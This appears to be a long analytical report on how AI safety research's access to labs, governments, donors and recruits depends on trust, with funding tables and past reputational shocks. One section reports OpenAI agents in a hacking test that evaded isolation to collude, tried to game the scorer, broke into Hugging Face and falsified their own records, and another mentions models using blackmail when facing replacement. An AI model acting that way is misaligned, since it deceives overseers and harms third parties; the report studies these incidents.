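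METR kept its access despite its harsh criticism, at least in the short run. On 5 November, about two weeks after that review, it published two more assessments based on much fuller access to Anthropic. The first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

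The private report again differed from the public one. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the figure was well below two.

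Fuller access brought more secrecy. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk and could say when a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of much of what it saw, and the labs have to trust METR with their secrets.

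### Investigating OpenAI's agents

The second case shows how much an investigation can depend on a company's willingness to keep helping. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, looked for ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face.

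On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let Greenblatt and two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. They had also researched how to falsify their own records, and the investigators found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts.

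The terms limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The questions covered the agents' identity, instructions, actions and reasoning, whether the agents had concealed anything or worked together, and whether the test had contributed. The investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it had arisen in training, nor could they assess the company's safeguards or planned fixes. OpenAI also set the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out later break-ins to its own systems.

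OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the investigators were free to describe the general terms of their work. They gave the company more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning and could publish only thirty, so they paraphrased others. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at about $400,000.

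About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model. The investigators could not query that model or run new experiments on it. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that accounted for the other 5% of the agents, for much of the analysis. They warned that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

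OpenAI originally offered the investigators only two days on its premises, but it invited them back twice, for six days in all. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit, the company gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board, which made the sample much more complete. It also raised their limit on model use tenfold, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. Until the third visit, the investigators mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name, for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

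OpenAI had no obligation to arrange those later visits. If it had not invited the investigators back after the first two days, the public would have received a less detailed and less accurate report, and no one could have pointed to a withdrawal of access. If an attack reduced a lab's goodwill, the lab could similarly keep all its formal agreements while answering fewer questions and issuing fewer invitations.

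In a footnote, the investigators wrote that METR's work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". They had worried that a damaging report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they said this worry had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. The admission is good evidence that trust matters to this kind of research, since it was embarrassing and METR could have left it out.

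But OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. It used the investigation in its own report on the attack, and it could tell the public that independent experts had investigated. The second reason applies mainly to well-known organisations, whose names reassure the public, and much less to unknown researchers with the same skills.

Some readers thought the terms were unacceptable. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong post about the report, said the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that the work could not count as independent because METR's future access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes under powers set by law. A third reader pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the team return when the first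 data proved inadequate.

METR has called for AI companies to log cases of misbehaviour by agents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If companies did this routinely, investigations would depend less on whether a particular company was willing at the time, but they would still need the companies' consent unless a law or contract required them.

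### What would survive a loss of goodwill

Research on open-weight models would best survive a loss of cooperation from the labs. Once a researcher has downloaded the weights, no lab can switch the model off or block the findings. The researcher can examine the model's internals, retrain it and remove its safeguards without signing a confidentiality agreement. METR already does some work of this kind. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists tests of two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, alongside tests of Anthropic's models.

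The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. This lag matters little for research on how language models work in general, but it matters more for detecting a dangerous ability that appears first in the most capable models. Open weights don't help answer questions about a particular company, such as whether its staff respond to alarms or what its unreleased models did last week. Developers could also stop publishing weights, so even research on open models depends on labs' choices in the long run, though not on whether they trust any particular researcher.

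Tests through public interfaces would mostly remain possible too. A lab can close an account that breaks its rules, but it would struggle to exclude every worried researcher from a product with so many customers. The more likely problem is that researchers would get only the version sold to ordinary customers. During the OpenAI investigation, the company's safeguards against hacking at first interfered with METR's analysis, and METR described getting a version without them as "crucial". An independent team without such help would also have to find its own $400,000 or run a much smaller study.

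Company promises offer some protection, but less than law does. Anthropic says that it and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A lab could replace METR with another evaluator and still keep this promise.

Legally required access is the strongest protection against a lab withdrawing its cooperation. The most important example is the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has let the European Commission enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes the models behind chatbots. The Commission can demand documents from a company that offers such a model in the EU. If these are not enough to show whether the company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk at European level, it can evaluate the model. To do so, it can request access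 through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers belong to the Commission, however, and independent researchers gain nothing from them directly. The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, so people from the AI safety field could take part. They would then need European officials to trust them, rather than a lab. If violence made officials unwilling to appoint anyone connected with the field, the evaluations would continue without its members.

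The Act also leaves out some of the most valuable evidence, because it generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as a research model that it did not intend to sell. A company could argue that the exemption covers such a model, even when it has caused harm outside the company.

Legal powers are also better at getting documents from labs than at getting staff to speak candidly. METR's investigators understood their data partly because OpenAI's researchers explained how they had put it together, at short notice and in a busy month. Staff answering a regulator that can fine their employer will probably consult a lawyer first and volunteer less. If labs cut off voluntary access and provided only what the law requires, outsiders might still get many of the same documents but would find them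 harder to interpret.

The table ranks the main activities from most to least dependent on discretionary access. The ranking is a judgement based on how each kind of access works, because no lab has yet withdrawn every kind at once.

| Activity | What it needs from a lab | Dependence on discretionary access | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how a lab trains or monitors its models | A job and managers' confidence | Almost total | Rules imposed by law |
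| Investigating an incident inside a lab | Records, computing power and staff time | Almost total | An official inquiry, where the law allows one |
| Reviewing unpublished risk documents | Private reports and answers to questions | Very high | Documents demanded by the European Commission, which the public may never see |
| Testing a model before release | Early access, often with safeguards removed | Very high | Testing on the day of release |
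| Studying the internals of a lab's own model | Weights or supervised use of them | Very high | Similar work on an open-weight model |
| Writing joint papers | Staff, models and approval to publish | High for new papers, none for published ones | Independent work on an open-weight model |
| Taking part in a lab-run fellowship | Selection, funding and supervision | High for the place, often low for the research | A university or independent programme |
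| Testing released models through public interfaces | An account and payment | Low | Another company's model |
| Studying open-weight models | Nothing after the download | Very low | Older open-weight models, if new releases stop |
| Evaluating a model for the European Commission | Compliance with the law | Very low for the lab's consent, high for the Commission's choice of experts | Tests through public interfaces |

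## How much influence in government, funding and recruitment depends on trust?

Besides access to labs, the AI safety field needs officials who will listen, donors who will pay its salaries, and capable people who want to join. An attack would give each group different reasons to pull back, and some could do so much faster than others.

### Official posts

Three public bodies do much of the official work on frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both began by testing models under voluntary agreements with labs, so they have needed the labs' goodwill much as METR does. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, helps enforce the AI Act and can use the Commission's legal powers if labs don't cooperate.

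Scientists on the staff of these bodies have formal appointments, and employment rules usually make it slow and awkward for a government to dismiss them because a stranger with similar fears committed a crime. Their influence is less secure than their jobs, since ministers can keep an institute open but stop asking for its opinion.

Distrust would probably affect hiring before it led to dismissals. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". Institutes that keep losing staff must keep recruiting, and a wary official could reject applicants from the AI safety field without giving the real reason. But the staff shortage also gives the field some protection, because few people outside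 it have the right skills.

A British government that broke with the field would also put some of its own research money and a source of recruits at risk. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. The fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to who pays for AI safety work. The institute is also one of the groups that supervise newcomers on MATS, a large research training programme, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

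Policy fellowships are less secure than staff jobs. Programmes such as Horizon in the United States and Talos in Europe help people who understand AI get placements in government and other policy organisations. Each placement lasts for a fixed time, and an office that becomes nervous can decline to take the next fellow. These programmes therefore need the trust of officials as well as money from donors.

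Expert panels give outsiders a more secure position. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can formally alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a serious risk. Members need the Commission's trust to be appointed, but they then have an official channel for their warnings, which private advisers lack.

### Private advice

Much of the field's policy work is not public. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, estimates that outsiders cannot see 70% of its work. This unseen work is mostly memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. Officials speak more freely to someone who will not publicise the conversation, so advisers who boast about their influence could lose it.

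Newcomers with technical training often treat a meeting as their only chance and arrive with a prepared warning about catastrophe. This can work with members of a parliament, because there are hundreds of others to try. It is riskier with ministers and their staff, because perhaps three or four of them matter for AI policy and they all know one another.

CeSIA has had more success by first helping officials with their existing work. An adviser might send an official a short note on a question that is puzzling them, or introduce them to someone useful. Weeks or months later, the official may ask about something closer to the adviser's own concerns, and by then there is enough trust for a frank answer. CeSIA worked this way on the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that asks AI companies to report on their safety practices. It helped add questions about whistleblower protection and about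 the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable.

Such an adviser also offers officials political cover, by showing them that another government document already uses the same wording or that a proposal is popular. CeSIA commissioned a poll in which French respondents favoured "red lines" for AI by nine to one, and it uses the result to reassure political advisers that they can support the idea safely. After an attack, an adviser who used to make a proposal safer to support might make it riskier, because a journalist could ask why the minister was taking advice from people who share an attacker's beliefs.

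Because the advice is private, an official who still finds it useful could keep taking it. Advisers who have met an official only once or twice and have not yet been useful are probably most at risk of losing access.

A country's constitution affects how much its AI policy depends on a few such relationships. In France the executive dominates AI policy, and CeSIA thinks briefing one ministerial adviser is worth far more than briefing one member of parliament. British prime ministers come from parliament and need its support, so briefing legislators makes more sense there. The campaign group ControlAI has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers and would keep most of its audience if it lost a dozen of them, while losing two contacts in Paris might leave CeSIA with none.

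Access to ministers is fragile even without violence, because it can disappear when a government changes. Also, if one careless group gives an official bad advice, the official may stop listening to all similar groups, and the others may never find out why.

There is little evidence that private advice changes policy. CeSIA can point to specific amendments, but one of its co-founders admits not knowing who caused many of the larger policy changes that people credit to insiders, and accepts that public pressure may have made officials receptive. Advisers tend to overestimate their own influence, and outsiders can't check their claims. The same secrecy would make it hard to measure how much an attack damaged advisers' access, because there is no public record of how often officials ignore their emails.

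### Where the money comes from

The data on funding are much better. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, lists 13 funders of AI safety. Together they gave about $566 million in 2025, and Manifund's figures imply about $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
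|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | 6% | $138 million | 7% |

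These figures are rough because many are estimates, some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another, and some totals include grants to other causes. For example, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants went to AI. But the main result holds even with a lower estimate of Coefficient Giving's spending. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, which would still make Coefficient Giving's share 69%.

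One way economists measure this kind of concentration is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide one by the total. Ten equal funders would give a result of ten. For AI safety, the result is about 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, so funding is as concentrated as if the field had two or three equal funders.

Even that overstates its diversity, because some of these funders draw on the same donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying the rest. Both men are also backing the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million. If Moskovitz lost confidence in the field, that would affect three of the 13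 funders.

Some organisations would struggle to survive without this money. Berger told Smith that the infrastructure Redwood Research provides "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Other groups have more varied funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of the research group FAR.AI, though three of them are also on Manifund's list.

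A typical grant at Coefficient needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, so an applicant may depend on the judgement of two people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting appeal for Coefficient's AI teams, says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. A recruiter has reason to make the job sound important, but the figure is believable given that Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

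### How fast donors could withdraw

Large funders can now move quickly. Twelve days after first talking to a mathematician, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for them to set up an institute. It could presumably stop approving new grants just as fast.

Existing grants would reduce the immediate harm of losing a funder. In 2026 Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, over three. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, about a third of the three-year sum, which suggests that the grant is paid yearly. An organisation with a grant like these would have time to look for other donors, but one that was about to apply for its first grant would have no money to cover its costs while it looked.

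The company that runs the grant process for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder, does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, according to Manifund. It also does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The rule about violence concerns what applicants themselves say, but the much broader rule about public debate could exclude a lawful protest group with harsh slogans.

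On 3 October 2026, three days after announcing its main round, the fund also withdrew a recommendation for one researcher because it found the researcher's public statements objectionable. It had already paid out an earlier grant.

Donors in other fields have cut off grantees over perceived support for violence. Contracts from the Sigrid Rausing Trust, a human rights foundation, forbid glorifying or promoting violence. The trust's *Statement* says that the foundation cancelled two grants after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. One of the recipients had called the massacre a "quality operation". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Single Instagram Post Cost One Nonprofit* reports that 18 Million Rising, an Asian American advocacy group, lost a quarter of its budget over an Instagram post that a funder's board read as welcoming the same attacks.

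In both cases the funder objected to what the group itself had published. These cases are good evidence that donors would drop an AI safety organisation that praised an attack, but weak evidence that they would drop one over an attack it had condemned, because neither group had condemned the violence. Under a strict contract, a careless post by an employee might harm an organisation's funding more than a stranger's crime would.

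### Money from labs and governments

Labs have given fairly little directly to independent safety research. Leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund has announced no new grantees in 2026 and seems to be winding down. Labs have given more to political work, including $40 million this year from Anthropic to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

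The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could soon become the second-largest funder. Manifund's $250 million estimate for 2026 is uncertain, because by 1 November the foundation had not published the AI grants it said in June it was finalising. If it does become the second-largest funder, about an eighth of the listed money will come from an organisation tied to the company whose chief executive was targeted in the April firebombing.

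Manifund's table doesn't list governments, so their share of funding is unknown. Individual government programmes are small compared with Coefficient's budget. For example, AI Forge, a programme of two American research agencies that works with CAISI, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year. Governments usually award money through published competitions and contracts with institutions. This should make it harder for one frightened official to block a particular researcher, though a government can still decide not to run the next competition.

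### Donors who work at a threatened company

Donations from lab employees may soon greatly change AI safety funding. Anthropic went public in November 2026. About half its staff take part in its share-donation scheme, and they have pledged roughly $23 billion, according to an estimate cited in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. These matching shares would be worth about $53 billion at $95 a share, though the price has since fallen below $90.

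Most of this money will go to other causes, such as global health. But if a tenth of the combined $76 billion went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $760 million a year, or about 40% of what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so they still have time to change their minds about which groups to support. The company's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the initial sale. The company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

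No published research covers how donors who work at AI labs would react to an attack on their employer, so what follows is inference. These employees would have more personal reasons to react than a foundation's staff. Someone who had to hide their badge on the way home, or whose colleague was hurt, might not want to support any group that calls their employer a threat to humanity. They might also worry that colleagues would find out about the donation.

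Employees who still hold shares also have a financial reason to avoid funding critics, because they lose money if a campaign against the company succeeds. Before the April attack, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quoted a prediction that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Violence would give donors who already have this conflict of interest a more respectable reason to drop a critic.

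However, an independent foundation may react to headlines that an Anthropic employee would ignore. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and share its fears, so they can easily tell a careful evaluator from a violent stranger. The trustees of a general foundation might know only that both talk about extinction. An independent foundation also has a public reputation to protect. Berger says that the label "effective altruist", which people often attach to Coefficient, has "a lot of baggage at this point".

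Employee donors would most likely keep funding AI safety but move their money from campaigners to technical researchers. PauseAI would lose little, since Transformer already thought it was unlikely to receive much of this money. METR would also lose little, because it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Groups that accept money from lab employees and also criticise labs in public have the most to lose.

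Some funders would be unaffected. The Astralis Foundation has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It hopes to direct about $100 million in 2026, which would be a useful fallback but is only a tenth of Coefficient's budget.

### Who joins the field

MATS is one of the main routes into AI safety research. Its fellows spend about three months on a project with an experienced mentor, and some stay for longer. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives these numbers of completed applications:

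| Cohort | Applications |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 |
| 7 | 878 |
| 8 | 1,454 |
| 9 | 1,296 |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 |

The record for summer 2026 doesn't measure the effect of the April attack, because applications had closed in January. MATS made about 120 offers in that round, roughly one for every 18 applicants.

MATS says that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The number working at labs is less clear. MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2025, but only 123 replied, and those with successful careers were probably more likely to reply. In nearly every cohort, the published results place most respondents at a frontier lab and most at an AI safety organisation. These categories must overlap, so the survey doesn't show how graduates divide between labs and independent groups.

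Lab fellowships lead more directly to jobs. Anthropic hired more than 40% of the first group in its fellows programme. The fellows' research has included work that reflects badly on AI products, such as a finding that models from several labs used blackmail when faced with replacement. A fellowship lets a lab watch someone work for months before offering them a job, so labs might rely on these programmes more if they became more suspicious of strangers.

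Trust affects the earlier stages too. MATS asks applicants for two references. Its analysis of several cohorts found that references from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other type. They were only modestly linked to mentors' later ratings of fellows' work, and other information in the application accounted for most of that link. These references therefore seem to help applicants get in more than they help MATS identify the best researchers. Former fellows also value the connections. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference.

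### Fewer applicants, or closed doors?

Violence could reduce recruitment by putting people off applying or by making employers reject people with links to the field. These two effects would look different in the data and need different remedies.

If some people stopped applying, those who still applied would have a better chance of getting in. MATS could lose half its applicants and still have about nine for each place.

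The damage to recruitment would depend on who stayed away. A student with few other plans might apply anyway, while an established security engineer or government scientist might decide that the field was no longer worth the risk to their reputation. MATS concluded that its applicant pool limits the quality of its fellows more than its selection method does, so losing even a few applicants could be serious if they were mostly the strongest candidates. Publicity could also attract recruits, because many people would learn from news of an attack that some experts fear extinction.

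If employers were screening out candidates with a visible link to AI safety, those candidates would get fewer interviews than equally qualified candidates without one, though applications could stay high. Researchers could not detect this from total hiring figures. They would have to compare similar candidates, for instance by sending employers CVs that differ only in a past role at an AI safety group. No public evidence so far shows employers screening candidates this way.

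It would make little sense for an AI safety organisation to treat an interest in AI safety as a warning sign, and MATS counts experience in the field in an applicant's favour. Employers are more likely to be wary of a connection to AI safety when it isn't a qualification for the job, such as a government job that needs security clearance or an ordinary engineering job at a lab.

Better pay, public reassurance and help with changing careers might bring back reluctant applicants, but a suspicious employer would be more likely to respond to a reference from someone they trust.

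### Comparing the three channels

The table compares the channels by how many gatekeepers control each one, how fast those gatekeepers could withdraw and how easily the field could find a replacement. The ratings are judgements, and they assume that gatekeepers want to withdraw, though an attack may not make them want to.

| Channel | Concentration | Speed of withdrawal | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
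| Private advice to ministers and their staff | Very high, often a few people per country | Days, without any announcement | Hard until the people in office change |
| Briefings for legislators | Low | Days for each office | Fairly easy, since there are many other legislators |
| Staff jobs in government institutes | Moderate | Slow for existing staff, immediate for new applicants | Moderate, because skills are scarce on both sides |
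| Philanthropic grants | Very high, with over half from one funder | Weeks for new grants, often years for existing ones | Hard now, perhaps easier once lab employees can give |
| New recruits | Low among applicants, higher among mentors and funders | At least one application round | Easy for beginners, slow for experienced people |

Private advice would probably suffer soonest, but the harm might stay within one country. If funders withdrew, established groups would take longer to suffer, but the harm would then spread much further, because philanthropic money also pays for a good deal of recruitment. For example, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, gives grants to people who want to move into AI safety, and in September 2026 it took over Coefficient's programme for career changes. It has raised $71 million, including a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. If Coefficient stopped giving,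 some people would lose their route into the field even though no employer had rejected them.

The field might find it harder to replace people than money. New donations could restore a budget within months, but replacing an experienced researcher or a trusted adviser takes years. Coefficient Giving says that its own staff time is the main limit on its work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

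## How easily has trust been lost for other reasons?

AI safety has already been through several shocks unrelated to violence. Between 2022 and 2026, the field lost a major donor to a fraud case, two of its allies lost their seats on OpenAI's board, and a new president cancelled its main American policy success. OpenAI also subpoenaed its critics, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. These cases give some idea of what gatekeepers withdraw under pressure and how long it takes to regain.

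### The collapse of FTX

Effective altruism is a movement to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many people entered AI safety through it, so its reputation affects theirs, though plenty of AI safety researchers have no connection with it. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* (2023) describes Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, as one of the movement's most famous adherents. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

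FTX's bankruptcy cut off its funding for AI safety at once. A forum post, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022, slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, then the second-largest funder, gave them in all of 2023. Some grantees may never have received the full amount, and many later grants had to be returned. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the loss of expected funding higher, at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year for work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety.

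The donor had no money left to give, so all of this could have happened without anyone losing trust in the field. The financial loss is therefore weak evidence about reputation, though it is a good reason to worry about a field that still gets over half its philanthropic money from one funder.

In December 2022 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists about the collapse of FTX. Their satisfaction with the community had fallen by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. Of the 951 people who gave ratings for both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score for after and 4% a higher one. About 30% had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with it. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* describes the drop in satisfaction as significant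 but small. Some readers thought this understated the drop, since people who rate a community at three out of ten have usually left it and don't answer its surveys.

Most outsiders hadn't noticed FTX's collapse. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) brings together several surveys. Of 233 university students who had come across effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or its founder. Among Americans who had heard of the movement, about 99% did not mention FTX. Their attitudes stayed positive and may have improved. But the few who knew about both thought much worse of effective altruism, by about 1.5 standard deviations, although that estimate is very uncertain.

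A lab executive or a minister's adviser probably has more in common with those few people than with the average American, so a reassuring public poll could miss most of the damage among the people who control access. The post also mentions claims that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. One of its writers suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimate how much anyone else cares about the movement's troubles, and no survey of officials settles whether they do.

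Behaviour changed more than the surveys might suggest. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) compares public figures from before and after the bankruptcy:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Donors to EA Funds, which pools donations for the movement's causes | More each month than in the same month a year earlier, since 2017 | About 20% fewer in September 2023 than a year earlier |
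| Subscribers to the movement's newsletter | About 290 gained per month | About 150 lost per month |
| New pledges to give away a share of income | Growing, with large spikes | About 70% fewer in 2023 than in 2022 |
| Active users of the movement's forum | Up 143% in a year by October 2022 | No growth between August 2022 and August 2023 |

The fall in pledges probably overstates the effect of the scandal. The head of Giving What We Can, which collects the pledges, replied that its board had paused the usual end-of-year campaigns for legal reasons, and that falling technology and crypto markets had left donors with less to give. But he still saw a sharp drop in daily pledges in mid-November 2022. Markets had been falling since the start of that year, so they don't explain the timing of that drop very well. At 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and sends many people into AI safety, several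 measures dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered by the third quarter.

The wider movement took longer to recover. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and local groups, had moderate declines in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. Zach Robinson, the centre's chief executive, wrote in its 2025 progress report that damage to the brand, "real and imagined", still made some potential recruits nervous. One candidate had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put effective altruism on her CV.

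Meanwhile, AI safety's access to governments grew. In April 2023, five months after FTX's bankruptcy, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. President Biden signed his executive order on AI that October. ChatGPT had come out the month FTX collapsed, and governments urgently wanted people who understood the technology. The field might have gained even more access without the scandal, but governments evidently needed its expertise enough to work with it anyway.

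### The OpenAI board

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned within days, with the support of Microsoft and most of the company's staff. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, three of the directors who had removed him, lost their board seats, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

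Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement, and commentators blamed the movement within days. Three days after the dismissal, *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) compared the crisis to the collapse of FTX. The next day, Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) quoted the funder Jaan Tallinn as saying that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes".

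The law firm WilmerHale later investigated and reached a different conclusion. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, but Toner's account is similar. She said that Altman was enraged by a paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and that he then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

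This is a fairly clear case of guilt by association. People blamed a philosophy for a decision that two of its adherents had made with others, and they did so nearly four months before the investigators reported. The case supports the premise that an act by a few people lowers trust in others who share their beliefs. However, the directors were much closer to the field than a lone attacker would be, and they had used real power over the company.

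The field lost a formal role. When OpenAI restored Altman to the board in March 2024, it did not bring back Toner or McCauley. Nobody measured how far managers' trust in safety staff fell, so the larger loss could be inside the company, where outsiders can't see it. But OpenAI did not cut off outside researchers. On 14 December 2023, less than four weeks after the dismissal, it announced $10 million in grants for technical safety research, open to academics, nonprofits and individuals. It may have planned the grants before the crisis, but it could easily have shelved them.

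The episode also makes one of the predictions about violence more believable. *Rejecting violence as an AI safety strategy* warned that staff would unite around a colleague who had been hurt, and most of OpenAI's staff united around Altman when he had only lost his job.

### A change of government

Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. President Trump rescinded it on his first day in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the Trump administration turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

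The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform on the grounds that the order held back innovation, not because of any scandal. Good behaviour by people in AI safety would probably have made no difference, and neither would better relationships with the officials who wrote the order, who had left. Transformer called the field's insider successes "fragile", and the order is the best example.

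The renamings are easier to overrate, because both institutes kept their technical staff working on dangerous capabilities and continued to test models from frontier labs. Researchers could tell from the new names which arguments the governments now wanted to hear, mainly ones about national security and competitiveness. Experts on cyberattacks or biological weapons could adapt easily, but people whose main concern was a loss of human control had to raise it less directly.

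Political opposition also became better funded. In August 2025 a network of political groups called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It planned to oppose candidates who did not support its pro-AI agenda. A politician who expects a well-funded opponent has a reason to avoid AI safety advocates, even trustworthy ones.

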